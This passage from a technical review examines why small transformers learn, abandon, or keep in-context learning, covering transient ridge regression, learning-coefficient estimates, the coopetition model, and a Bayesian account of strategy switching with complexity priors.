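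### Transient ridge

Carroll and colleagues use the formula to explain why ridge regression emerges and then fades during training, which they call transient ridge. As M grows, dMMSE has a smaller accuracy advantage over ridge regression and must store more tasks, which should raise its LLC, while the LLC of ridge regression should stay the same. When M is small, dMMSE should therefore be both simpler and more accurate than ridge regression. When M is intermediate, there should be a tradeoff between loss and complexity that changes during training. When M is large, the switch from ridge regression to dMMSE should not happen before training ends.

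Their main network was a 2-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters. The tasks had d = 8, up to L = 16 examples per sequence and noise of variance 0.125. (The paper writes D and K for d and L.) They trained 24 copies from the same initial weights. One copy drew a new task for every sequence, which amounts to an infinite M, and the others used values of M from 1 to 32,768. Each run lasted 150,000 steps of 1,024 sequences, without weight decay. The sets of tasks were nested, so one task appeared in every training set, which let them compare all the networks directly.

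For this comparison they used joint trajectory principal component analysis. At each of about 2,200 checkpoints, they recorded a network's predictions on the same 512 sequences from the shared task. With 16 predictions per sequence, this gives 8,192 numbers, which they treated as the coordinates of one point. A training run is then a path through an 8,192-dimensional space. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the points from all the runs together vary most, so the paths can be drawn in two dimensions.

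The first direction mainly followed progress on the shared task. The second separated ridge regression from dMMSE, although the researchers had not used either formula to find it. They added both predictors to the plot afterwards. The paths matched what they expected from the tradeoff:

| Task diversity M | Expected position of dMMSE relative to ridge | Path during training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Much lower loss, lower LLC | To dMMSE, with a slight improvement on new tasks at 6 and 8 |
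| 16 to 128 | Lower loss, higher LLC | Increasingly towards ridge, then to dMMSE |
| 182 and 256 | Between the cases above and below | Ends between the two predictors |
| 362 and above | Slightly lower loss, much higher LLC | To ridge, without leaving it |

The analysis used only a task from training, so the bend in the middle range shows that a network's behaviour on familiar data, and not just its error on new tasks, resembled ridge regression before it resembled dMMSE. Predictions made after two to four examples contributed most to the second direction. That many examples may be enough to identify a stored task, but they are too few for ridge regression to determine all eight dimensions.

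The plots also call for caution because the two directions accounted for only 27.5% of the variation, and principal component analysis can produce curved paths with turning points even from a random walk. Carroll and colleagues trust the bend because it coincided with the minimum error on new tasks. The shape of the paths depended noticeably on whether the checkpoints were evenly spaced in time or concentrated early in training. Carroll and colleagues trained the main network only once at each M, although three smaller architectures showed the same pattern.

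### Estimating the complexity of a trained network

The paths alone do not show that complexity caused the bend. For that, Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC of each network at the end of training. Nobody can measure the volume around millions of weights directly, so they used a method from Lau and colleagues that perturbs the weights and records how much the loss rises:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell(w)] - \ell(w^*)\right)$$

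Here β is an inverse temperature, unrelated to the sharpness of attention, and a smaller β allows larger perturbations. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over weights near $w^*$, sampled by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes gradient steps with added noise and a pull back towards $w^*$. A direction in which the loss is quadratic adds one half to the estimate, however steep it is, and a direction in which the loss is constant adds nothing.

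As expected, the loss gap between dMMSE and ridge regression narrowed as M grew, and the estimated LLC of networks that ended near dMMSE rose with M, passing the value for ridge regression at about the point where transience began. Networks with large M had nearly the same LLC as the network trained with infinite M, which served as the reference for ridge regression.

But the LLC of the networks near dMMSE stopped rising once M exceeded 32. This fits poorly with the explanation, because a network that stores 128 tasks should be more complex than one that stores 32. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks may have approximated dMMSE incompletely. At large M, where the complexity of dMMSE matters most, no network reached dMMSE, so its LLC could not be estimated. The claim that dMMSE is much more complex there is therefore an extrapolation.

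The sampling was least reliable for the networks with small M, whose estimates supply the rising part of the curve, and some of their runs had not settled. Most of the runs failed one standard test of convergence, but Carroll and colleagues disregarded it because the remaining drift was usually below 1% or 2%. They also set $n\beta$ to 30, while the recommended value in the theory is $\beta = 1/\log n$, which makes $n\beta$ equal 30 only when $n$ is about 150 examples. The estimates therefore describe a wider neighbourhood of each solution than should matter after millions of sequences.

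Later work has not removed the doubts about sampling. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that existing guarantees of convergence rely on assumptions that probably fail when many directions are free. In their benchmark, a version of the sampler that adapts its step size to each weight performed best, whereas Carroll and colleagues used the plain version. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives a method that always finds the exact coefficient, but only for functions of two variables. Lau and colleagues found their estimator accurate in deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, where the true values are known, but nobody has such values for a transformer.

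Carroll and colleagues also tracked the LLC during training. At some of the smaller intermediate values of M, it jumped at about the time the network began to depart from ridge regression, as expected for a move to a more complex solution. At larger intermediate values, the jump was weak or absent. By then, the LLC was falling in all the networks, possibly because some of their internal weights had collapsed towards zero, and this decline may have hidden the change.

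### Gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling

The free energy formula describes a posterior distribution, which can move all its weight to a distant region as soon as the data favour it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead follows a single path, using the gradient on a small random batch at each step, so it can reach another solution only step by step. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning and does not apply directly to SGD.

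In the polygon experiment, the posterior switched from pentagon to hexagon, but Chen and colleagues never observed this switch during SGD training. They suggest that the two solutions may be far apart or separated by a barrier of high loss. They therefore hypothesize only that every transition in SGD should have a counterpart in the posterior, not the reverse. The SGD transitions they observed all lowered the loss and raised the estimated LLC, as the hypothesis requires, though it remained unclear whether two of them had a counterpart in the posterior.

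Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the gap and claim only that SGD seems to follow a qualitatively similar tradeoff, under some as yet unidentified principle. One difficulty is that the formula applies to local minima of the expected loss. If ridge regression were a deep local minimum at finite M, SGD could get stuck there. If it were only a flat region with a path of decreasing loss to dMMSE, SGD could leave it, but the formula would not strictly apply.

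Some recent mathematics supports part of the analogy. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies gradient descent with equal random noise in every direction and a very small learning rate. The analysis indicates that, among weights that fit a fixed dataset perfectly, the noise pulls the network towards solutions with a lower LLC, and that the pull becomes extremely strong near them. The proof does not establish full convergence to this behaviour, and it does not cover the uneven noise of ordinary SGD. Because it compares only solutions of equal loss, the result gives a reason to expect SGD to reach simple solutions, but does not explain the later move from ridge regression to a more complex solution with a lower loss.

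Another approach is to treat SGD as sampling from a modified posterior. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model late training as slow diffusion through a porous material and derive a posterior adjusted for how easily SGD can reach each region. Their result applies within a region where the LLC is roughly constant, so it does not cover a move between two solutions of different complexity. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses a simpler version for small steps, small batches and slowly varying noise, in which the learning rate and batch size set the temperature of the posterior. In Lau and colleagues' experiments on image networks, higher learning rates and smaller batches gave lower LLC estimates and better test accuracy, which loosely fits this picture.

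Grokking is harder to fit into the formula. When a memorizing and a generalizing solution have the same loss, the term $\lambda\log n$ favours the simpler one at every $n$, so the first two terms cannot explain why a network memorizes first and generalizes later. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes transitions where complexity falls at equal loss as tradeoffs between complexity and smaller terms in the free energy. Those smaller terms are poorly understood, and Carroll and colleagues assume they cancel in regression.

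### Training steps are not sample size

In the formula, n is the number of examples in the posterior, whereas transience happens over training steps t. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) states the usual link between them as a hypothesis that SGD's preference at step t matches the posterior's for some n that increases with t. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, set n to the batch size times the number of steps, but say that the exact relation remains an open problem.

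Their experiment supports the predicted order of solutions. They trained a network to move through a grid to a piece of cheese that was often, but not always, in the top-left corner. It first learned to head up and left, then to collect cheese on the way to the corner, and finally to go directly to the cheese. Across 25 networks, the average LLC estimates in these phases were 28, 126 and 329. During the last phase, the estimate gradually fell while the behaviour stayed the same, which fits Larsson's result for solutions of equal loss.

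A rough calculation for M = 64 shows that the timing in regression does not fit such a direct conversion. After five examples, ridge regression still has no information about three of the eight dimensions, which adds about 3 to its expected squared error. By then, dMMSE has almost always identified the task. Dividing squared error by twice the noise variance, or 0.25, converts it into negative log probability, so this prediction alone creates a loss gap of at least 10 per sequence. The complexity gap cannot exceed half the number of parameters, about 1.3 million. Even at this maximum, the formula puts the switch at no more than 1.9 million sequences, or about step 1,900. In the experiment, error on new tasks kept falling until step 9,200.

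This calculation ignores the smaller terms, but a realistic complexity gap would put the switch much earlier still. Either only a small fraction of the sequences counts towards the effective n, or most of the delay comes from the time SGD needs to find dMMSE. The second explanation would be closer to Nguyen and Reddy's race model.

The change in timing with M is also hard to explain. The minimum error on new tasks came at step 3,180 for M = 32 and at step 14,700 for M = 128. Since the estimated LLC hardly changed between them, the loss gap would have to shrink about fourfold to account for the delay. That seems unlikely, because identifying one of 128 tasks takes only two more bits than identifying one of 32, and a typical example at this noise level provides about three bits.

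The learning rate complicates any conversion between t and n. It rose steadily over the first 50,000 steps, and every network that later moved away from ridge regression reached its minimum error on new tasks within that period. If the learning rate sets the temperature of an effective posterior, the temperature was changing throughout the part of training that the formula is meant to explain. Repeating the runs with several constant learning rates would show how much the timing depends on the learning rate.

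So far, the account gives the direction of the switch but not its timing. Carroll and colleagues correctly predicted that networks would leave ridge regression later as M increased, but they did not calculate a switching step from the measured losses and LLCs. Wurgaft and colleagues, who measure complexity by compression instead, fit a similar tradeoff to the course of training.

### Why some networks never leave ridge

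The formula implies that dMMSE should eventually be favored over ridge regression at every finite M, because any loss gap multiplied by n outgrows a fixed complexity gap multiplied by log n. But the networks with M of 362 or more stayed near ridge regression to the end of training. Carroll and colleagues consider four explanations and do not settle on one.

The network may lack the capacity to store the tasks accurately enough to beat ridge regression. Smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, which fits this explanation. But 362 tasks of eight numbers each are fewer than 3,000 numbers, so a simple shortage of storage is doubtful in a network with 2.65 million parameters. Alternatively, training may have stopped too soon, but the error on new tasks at M = 362 reached its minimum at step 28,300, and the network still had not moved to dMMSE more than 120,000 steps later.

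Another possibility is that networks become less able to change as training continues. The general decline in LLC began roughly when networks near the threshold would have had to leave ridge regression, and the collapse of internal weights could have made further change difficult. Later training steps would then contribute less to the effective n than earlier ones. The last possibility is that SGD does not follow the Bayesian tradeoff at large M. Continuing the runs on a smaller set of tasks, from checkpoints before and after the decline, would help distinguish these explanations. If only the later checkpoints failed to move to dMMSE, a loss of flexibility would be the likelier cause.

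## Models in which the strategies share parts

In the race model, copying and memorizing are separate circuits that affect each other only through the loss. In *Strategy Coopetition*, Singh and colleagues found that the two strategies share some attention heads in a network that loses ICL. Their small mathematical model includes this overlap. "Coopetition" is a game theory term for cooperation between rivals.

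### A hybrid of recall and copying

The network was a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no MLP. It trained on 12,800 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. The context held two image-label pairs, and one of them always showed the same character as the query. ICL appeared and then faded, as in the 2023 study of transience, but pure IWL did not replace it. When the context lacked the right label, the trained network produced that label only 0.08% of the time.

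The replacement was context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), which works only if the right label appears somewhere in the context, though not necessarily beside the right item. Suppose K goes with 7 throughout training. Given "R 7, P 2, K ?", a network with this hybrid strategy answers 7, because it has memorized that 7 belongs to K and finds a 7 to copy. Given "R 4, P 2, K ?", it fails because there is no 7 to copy. Singh (2025), in *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers*, notes that every training sequence contained the right label, so the network never had to answer without it.

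Both strategies end with the same step, in which a layer-2 head attends to a label and copies it to the output. In ICL, layer-1 heads tag each label with the item before it, so that layer 2 can find the label whose item matches the query. In the hybrid, each label attends to itself in layer 1, and layer 2 finds the label that the network learned to associate with the query during training. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences while the balance between them shifted. When the researchers put the final layer-2 weights into earlier saved copies of the network, its behaviour hardly changed, except during the initial plateau, so the switch happened in layer 1.

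### Help from the rival strategy

Singh and colleagues tested whether the strategies only compete by reassigning the labels in every sequence, so that only ICL could work. If they did, ICL should have appeared sooner, but the loss stayed on a long plateau. Giving the model layer-2 weights from the end of a standard run removed most of the delay.

Those weights might have been useful because of the earlier ICL phase. To test this, the researchers took layer-2 weights from a network trained only on sequences that the hybrid could solve and ICL could not. These weights also enabled ICL, but only if they were taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into that run. Later weights had probably become too specialized. A network that had fully learned the hybrid did not acquire ICL when it continued training on the standard data, so the hybrid helps ICL only while the hybrid is still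 forming.

*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* predicts the opposite for its one-layer network, where memorization can only delay ICL. The architectures may explain the difference, since the two-layer network has no separate MLP for memorizing and both of its strategies depend on attention heads in layer 2. (The conference version lists Gautam Reddy as Gautam Reddy Nallamala, so "Nguyen and Nallamala (2025)" refers to the same account.)

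When strategies share parts, a network can learn one strategy because it lies close to the path towards the strategy that replaces it. Training towards the hybrid builds layer-2 heads, which ICL can use before the network has memorized 12,800 associations. But the hybrid does not need an ICL phase. When the researchers prevented layer-1 heads from attending to the previous token, ICL never appeared, and the hybrid still formed on nearly the same schedule. In some kernel models the connection is closer, and generalization is a stage of memorizing.

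### The minimal model

The model extends one from *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), which divided an induction head into three parts: the layer-1 step, matching and copying. That study held some parts in their finished state throughout training and observed how the network learned the rest. When two parts were held this way, the third improved smoothly. When the network learned all three together, the loss plateaued and then dropped abruptly, because each part is of little use without the others.

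To represent this, the 2024 model multiplies three vectors. The 2025 model adds a second strategy that shares two of them:

$$\ell = \left(\lVert a^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\right)\lVert s^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^* - s\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \rho\lVert a\otimes s\rVert^2$$

The product $a\otimes b\otimes c$ is the table of all products of one entry from each vector, and the stars mark target values. The vector $a$ stands for layer 1's part in ICL, $s$ for layer 1's part in the hybrid, and $b$ and $c$ for the shared parts in layer 2. (The paper writes **d**, $\mu_1$ and α for $s$, μ and ρ.) The first bracket contains the error of ICL, and the factor after it is the error of the hybrid.

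The terms are easier to follow if we replace each vector by a single number that grows from near 0 to its target of 1:

$$\ell = \left((1-abc)^2 + \mu\right)(1-sbc)^2 + \rho a^2s^2$$

Cooperation comes from $b$ and $c$. Early in training, gradient descent raises $b$ at a rate of about $2c\,(a + (1+\mu)s)$, compared with $2ca$ without the hybrid. If $a$ and $s$ start equal, the hybrid slightly more than doubles the growth rates of $b$ and $c$. Larger values of $b$ and $c$ then speed up the growth of $a$.

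The two strategies compete in two ways. Because the model multiplies their errors, the better one strategy works, the less benefit there is in improving the other. The last term also penalizes $a$ and $s$ being large at the same time, which represents the conflict over layer 1.

In the simulations, $a$, $b$ and $c$ had 20 entries each and $s$ had 160, which made the hybrid slower to learn. ICL therefore came first. Once $a$, $b$ and $c$ have reached 1 in the simplified version, $s$ changes at the rate

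$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2\mu(1-s) - 2\rho s$$

With the paper's values, μ = ρ = 0.1, $s$ would settle at one half if $a$ stayed at 1. However, as $s$ grows, the last term pushes $a$ down. This raises ICL's error, which pushes $s$ up harder and lowers $a$ further. As $s$ approaches 1, the factor $(1-sbc)^2$ means that restoring $a$ would no longer reduce the loss. The process ends at zero loss with $a = 0$ and $s = b = c = 1$, so ICL has disappeared but the layer-2 parts it used remain.

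In the full model, the hybrid's error also rose slightly as ICL became nearly complete, then fell again. The researchers had not designed the model to show this, but they found a similar bump when they looked back at the transformer's loss on the hybrid test. This supports the model, although the choice of μ, ρ and the vector sizes sets in advance both the order of learning and which strategy dominates in the end. The model does not derive these from the data or predict the number of training steps before the switch.

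The transformer's behaviour was also more varied than the model's. With two attention-only layers, ICL emerged only when the network learned its position encodings, not when it used either of two standard fixed schemes. With MLPs and only five drawings per character, ICL faded and later returned, whereas nothing in the model's final state would restore it.

### Making in-context learning last

The constant μ gives the hybrid its final advantage, because even a perfect ICL circuit leaves a loss of μ times the hybrid's error. If μ = 0, either strategy can bring the main part of the loss to zero. In the simplified equation, $s$ then decays at the rate $2\rho s$ once ICL is complete, so the strategy learned first persists. Simulations of the full model gave the same result.

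To apply this to a transformer, Singh and colleagues looked for what made copying worse than the hybrid. Copying requires matching two different drawings of the same character, while the hybrid links each drawing to a fixed label. They removed this disadvantage by showing the same drawing in the context and the query. Each character still had 20 drawings across the training data, so the memorizing task was unchanged.

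ICL then lasted to the end of training in the two-layer network. When labels conflicted, the network almost always followed the context. A 12-layer network like those in the 2023 study also kept ICL, but this is weaker evidence because ICL had only partly faded in the comparison run. ICL also lasted in Nguyen and Reddy's task, which uses exact copies, when weight decay was very weak.

This test supports the model's assumption about final error more than its assumption about sharing. The gated two-predictor model, whose predictors share no parts, would also predict that ICL lasts longer when copying becomes more accurate. The evidence for sharing comes from moving layer-2 weights between networks.

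### Reducing training to a few directions

The minimal model assumes a representation of a transformer's parts. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* instead derives a small set of variables from symmetries in the data. The tasks consist of short blocks of tokens, such as item-label pairs, followed by an incomplete block. Some common tokens have fixed partners that a network can memorize. Rare tokens get new vectors in every sequence, so the network can handle them only through ICL.

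Exchanging common tokens while keeping partners together does not change the distribution of the data, and neither does shifting the positions of whole blocks. The average gradient therefore has the same symmetries. If the network's weights start with these symmetries, exact gradient descent on the average loss preserves them. The set of weights with these symmetries is therefore an invariant manifold, which here is a flat subspace.

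For a network with two attention layers and one head in each, this subspace has 28 dimensions. The first layer contributes four directions, because its head can compare a token with itself or its partner, and a position with itself or the one before it. The second layer contributes 16, because its queries and keys can each use either the original input or the first head's output. The output matrix contributes the other eight. Only four of the 28 directions grew appreciably in training. Three form an induction head (attending to the previous token, matching and copying), and the fourth recalls a token's partner directly.

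The paper then calculates how recall slows ICL. Let $f_r$ be the fraction of queries with rare tokens, and $f_v$ the fraction of common-token queries whose answer differs from the usual partner. Once recall is complete and the vocabulary is large, the gradient for ICL shrinks by the factor

$$f_r + (1-f_r)f_v$$

This is the share of queries that recall cannot answer. If both fractions are 0.1, the factor is 0.19, so learning ICL takes about five times as long. The factor plays the same role as the memorizer's remaining error in the race model, but here it has a lower limit because no network can memorize the rare tokens, so recall can delay ICL but not prevent it. In long contexts, the ICL gradient is also proportional to how many times the matching pair appears, which explains why burstiness helps. The fraction $f_v$ corresponds to giving a character several labels in the 2022 experiments,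 not to showing different drawings of it, so the formula does not explain the effect of varied drawings.

The experiments support the four directions better than they support the size of the delay. In the main run, recall did appear before ICL, but 90% of tokens were rare, so the formula predicts a slowdown of at most a tenth. To test what the directions do, the researchers removed all the trained weights except those along chosen directions:

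| Weights kept | ICL accuracy | IWL accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| The three induction-head directions | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| The recall direction | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The network had clearly memorized the partners, but its accuracy on the IWL test was only 0.22, probably because the induction head copied a wrong token when the context had no match. Restricting training to the four directions gave similar learning curves. In two five-layer networks trained on a harder task, discarding all weights outside the corresponding subspace changed accuracy from 94% to 95% in one and left it at 91% in the other.

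These networks had fixed, non-overlapping channels for each head's output, as the theory assumes. The proof shows that weights in the subspace stay there, but only the experiments indicate that ordinary random weights move towards it. The theory does not explain transience, since rare tokens always require ICL and the experiments never show ICL fading. However, the 28 directions include the parts of Singh and colleagues' hybrid, namely attention to a query's partner in the context and the copying step that the induction head also uses. The direction for attending to the partner did not grow, possibly because the network had only eight pairs to memorize and could recall them directly.

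### How the starting weights select a circuit

Sharing also affects which of several ICL circuits a network learns. An induction head needs attention heads in two layers, so a three-layer network with one head per layer can build one from layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. The researchers trained several thousand such networks on data that only ICL could solve. They varied the initial strength of matching in the 1–2 and 2–3 circuits and set all other directions to zero.

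When matching in the 2–3 circuit started strong, that circuit often won. Strong initial matching in the 1–2 circuit tended to favour the 1–3 circuit instead. The 1–2 and 1–3 circuits both use layer 1 to attend to the previous token, so an early advantage for one can help build a part that the other needs. The 1–2 circuit won only when matching started strong in both the 1–2 and 2–3 circuits. According to the paper, the 2–3 circuit then holds back the 1–3 circuit, so the 1–2 circuit wins.

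The 2–3 circuit had sharp boundaries with the other two, while the boundary between the cooperating 1–2 and 1–3 circuits was gradual. Training curves from 12 runs appear to fit this account, but the paper does not derive the boundaries mathematically. The experiment also confined training to seven directions, with only two starting above zero. An ordinary random start gives every direction some initial strength, so these results do not yet predict which circuit an ordinary transformer will learn.

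## Strategy choice as rational inference

Unlike Carroll and colleagues, Wurgaft and colleagues also fit the timing of the switch from ridge regression to dMMSE. Their model leaves out weights and circuits and is based on rational analysis, an approach John R. Anderson introduced in cognitive science. A rational analysis explains what a learner does as the best adaptation to its environment, given its goal and computational limits. For a network, the environment is the training data, the goal is a low loss, and the limits are the biases of the architecture and training method.

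Raventós and colleagues called the learning of ridge regression non-Bayesian, because a Bayesian learner that knows the M training tasks would use dMMSE. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that this conclusion depends on the assumptions, because a learner also has to choose between the two predictors. A learner with a strong bias towards simple solutions should prefer ridge regression until the data outweigh the bias.

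### A weighted average of two predictors

For a given input, let $q_{\text{mem}}$ and $q_{\text{gen}}$ be the outputs of the memorizing and generalizing predictors (the paper writes M and G). The model expects the network's output to be

$$q = \pi\,q_{\text{mem}} + (1-\pi)\,q_{\text{gen}}$$

where π is the posterior probability of the memorizing predictor after training. If dMMSE predicts 2.0 for a regression target, ridge predicts 1.0 and π is 0.3, the network should output 1.3. The model is hierarchical because each predictor is already a Bayesian average over tasks, and π averages over the two predictors.

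Training changes only π. The calculation is easier with the log-odds $\eta = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$, which are zero when the predictors have equal weight. Bayes' rule splits them into two terms:

$$\eta = \log\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{mem})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{gen})} + \log\frac{P(\text{mem})}{P(\text{gen})}$$

The first term compares how well the predictors explain the training data. The second is the preference between them before any data arrive.

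### Deriving the log-odds

The loss is again the average negative log probability, so for an ideal learner the first term after $n$ sequences is $n\,\Delta\ell(M)$. Here $\Delta\ell(M) = \ell_{\text{gen}} - \ell_{\text{mem}}$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is than the generalizing predictor's on the training tasks.

Networks make poorer use of their data than an ideal learner. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that the loss falls as a power of the number of training steps, as it does in the scaling laws of larger models:

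$$\ell(t) \approx \ell(\infty) + A\,t^{-\alpha}$$

Here $A$ is a constant and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. This $\alpha$ is not the Zipf exponent or the gate from earlier sections. Summing the second term over all steps gives $A\,t^{1-\alpha}/(1-\alpha)$. They divide this total by the loss that an ideal learner would remove in one update, which they take to be the predictor's average loss, to get an effective amount of data, $\gamma\,t^{1-\alpha}$, where $\gamma$ collects the constants. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a network needs four times as many steps to double its effective data.

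This step has a gap. If γ contains the predictor's own loss, it differs between the two predictors, and multiplying it by that loss gives the same product for both, so the first term would vanish. The derivation works only because Wurgaft and colleagues treat γ as a single constant. That is reasonable if the effective amount of data is a property of the network, but it makes the power law for evidence a separate assumption, not a consequence of the scaling law.

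The second term comes from a prior that favours short programs. Let $K$ be a predictor's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that implements it. The prior probability is proportional to $2^{-K^\beta}$, where the exponent β adjusts program length to what a transformer finds costly. (This β is unrelated to the sharpness of attention.) Putting the terms together gives

$$\eta(t,M) = \gamma\,t^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta\ell(M) - \Delta K(M)^\beta$$

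The last term is shorthand for $\ln 2\,\left(K_{\text{mem}}(M)^\beta - K_{\text{gen}}^\beta\right)$, so β applies to each complexity before the subtraction. This penalty does not change during training, whereas the penalty in singular learning theory grows with the logarithm of the sample size.

Early in training, the penalty dominates and the network generalizes. As evidence accumulates, the loss term exceeds the penalty and the network switches to the memorizing predictor, which is transience. When M is large, storing the tasks makes the penalty large and Δℓ is small, so training may end before the switch happens, which would look like a task diversity threshold.

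### Measuring complexity by compression

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity, but the size of any compressed version of a program gives an upper bound. Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor as a short Python program, stripped out comments and unnecessary spaces, and added any tables of numbers the program needed. They stored the tables as successive differences to expose patterns. They then compressed each program and its tables together with four standard tools (lzma, bzip2, brotli and zstd) and kept the smallest result.

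In the urn task, the memorizing predictor must store the colour proportions of all M urns. These proportions are random and hardly compress, so the predictor's size grows roughly linearly with M. The generalizing predictor only counts colours, and its size stays the same as M grows. The size estimates exclude the PyTorch library that both programs call. They therefore leave out the complexity of its operations, some of which may be much harder than others for a transformer to implement.

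### When the switch comes

The network should be halfway between the predictors when η = 0. Solving for the training time gives

$$t^* = \left(\frac{\Delta K(M)^\beta}{\gamma\,\Delta\ell(M)}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

With α = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so doubling the ratio of complexity to loss multiplies the switching time by four.

As an invented example, suppose the memorizing program takes 10,000 bits and the generalizing one 2,500, with γ = 1 and Δℓ = 0.1. At β = 0.5, the powered sizes are 100 and 50, so the penalty is 50 ln 2, or about 34.7. With α = 0.5, the switch to memorizing comes after about 120,000 steps. If evidence accumulated at the ideal rate (α = 0), it would come after 347 steps. If α stayed at 0.5 but program length counted in full (β = 1), it would take 2.7 billion. Wurgaft and colleagues saw errors in the same directions when they removed the exponents from their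 fitted model, which memorized far too early without α and penalized complexity far too heavily without β.

The formula also shows how $t^*$ should grow with M. While the stored table is short compared with the program around it, the penalty is roughly proportional to M, and $t^*$ grows as $M^{1/(1-\alpha)}$, which is always faster than linear. Once the table is much longer than the program, the exponent drops to $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, which exceeds 1 only if β is greater than 1 − α. In both cases, $t^*$ grows even faster because Δℓ shrinks as M increases. As Δℓ approaches zero, $t^*$ approaches infinity and the network should generalize however long it trains.

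### Tests in three tasks

Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers on urns, linear regression and item-label classification. In the classification task, the query and the context items carry separate noise. Recall has a lower loss than copying because it compares the noisy query with a stored clean item, instead of with a noisy context item.

For each combination of task, input dimension d, context length L and network width, they trained 11 networks with M from 4 to 4,096, usually for 100,000 steps. They plotted behaviour against t and M for each combination, which gave 72 maps. For each map, they fitted α, β and γ to the networks' outputs at 80% of the points and held out the other 20%.

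They also measured where each network stood between the two predictors, without using the formula for η. If $D$ is a measure of the distance between outputs, the relative distance is

$$r = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{D(\text{network},\text{gen}) - D(\text{network},\text{mem})}{D(\text{gen},\text{mem})}\right)$$

This is 0 for a network that matches the generalizing predictor and 1 for one that matches the memorizing predictor, so it should agree with π.

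| Task | Measure of fit to outputs | Mean fit | Correlation of π with relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | $R^2$ | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | Agreement | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Urns | Spearman rank correlation | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The three fits use different measures, so their sizes can't be compared directly. A rank correlation measures only whether the predicted values are in the right order, and a high $R^2$ is easier to reach in regression because both predictors approach the correct answer as the context grows. The last column is the more demanding comparison because it depends on where the network falls between the two predictors.

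The model does not cover the beginning of training. At t = 0, the log-odds are strongly negative, which would mean that an untrained network already generalizes. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply the model only once some mixture of the two predictors describes the network's outputs well. They set this cut-off by rule of thumb and made it stricter for regression than for the other tasks.

### Predictions beyond the fit

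If η grows as $t^{1-\alpha}$, the relative distance should follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against $t^{1-\alpha}$. The urn networks showed this shape, but with a constant learning rate many curves levelled off before reaching 1. The model does not allow a permanent mixture when one predictor has the lower loss.

Wurgaft and colleagues compare this to simulated annealing, in which a random search settles on the best solution only if its noise decreases slowly. Lowering the learning rate during training did bring some networks closer to the predicted curve. But in regression, this effect appeared when the learning rate took 500 steps to warm up and mostly disappeared when it took 5,000. The formula contains no learning rate, so it cannot explain this difference.

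Their dispute with Raventós and colleagues about high M also rests on the relative distance, which kept rising even where the networks still generalized after 100,000 steps. But a network can get closer to ridge regression while its relative distance rises. Suppose the predictors are a distance of 1 apart, and a network moves from 0.3 to 0.2 away from ridge and from 1.0 to 0.8 away from dMMSE. Its relative distance then rises from 0.15 to 0.20. In regression with 256 or 512 tasks, both distances fell in this way. A rising relative distance therefore suggests a later switch but does not establish it.

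The model also predicts that behaviour changes fastest near η = 0. Wurgaft and colleagues cite the curvature of the relative distance as support, but they calculate it from S-shaped curves fitted to the data. Such curves bend most on either side of their midpoint, so the result adds little evidence for the prediction.

The prediction about switching times is more informative. Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks on urns with d = 8 and L = 128, using a decaying learning rate, for 100,000 steps at M up to 128, 2 million at M = 256 and 10 million at M = 512. The switching time grew faster than linearly with M and followed the predicted curve at first, but the last two observed switches came later than predicted. The researchers suggest that the benefit of lowering the learning rate wears off in long runs. That may be right, but these two points are also the furthest beyond the usual training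 time, where a forecast would be most useful.

### How much the fit establishes

One objection is that the parameters come from the same networks whose behaviour the model explains. Wurgaft and colleagues answer that fitting the mixture directly, as an earlier method did, takes a separate weight for every point on a map, or more than 900 in many cases, and cannot predict any point left out. Three parameters per map is a large reduction. But the held-out points lie on the same grid as the fitted ones, so the test mostly shows that the formula interpolates well. There are also 216 parameters across the 72 maps, and the model does not say in advance what they should be for a new network. (β, for example, was smaller in wider networks.)

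The exponent α could be checked independently. The derivation takes it from the decline of the training loss, but Wurgaft and colleagues fitted it to the outputs along with β and γ. If the value measured from loss curves matched the fitted one, we would have much better evidence that the formula explains learning and doesn't just describe it well.

The restriction to two predictors is easier to defend, because their mixture fits well on the tasks Wurgaft and colleagues studied. They also considered alternatives, such as always predicting the average, but these described the networks poorly after a very short period of training. They expect that adding more predictors for Markov chains would be straightforward.

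A related difficulty is that different beliefs about the task can produce the same predictions. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, avoid this by having the network continue a sequence many times. With urns, the colour frequencies in each long continuation give one sample from the distribution over urns that the network's predictions imply. Samples from a memorizing network should fall close to the M stored urns, while those from a generalizing network should spread continuously. Using this method, Aswadi and colleagues found both the diversity threshold and transience in urns, regression and Markov chains. Their result supports the two-predictor description but does not test the formula for π.

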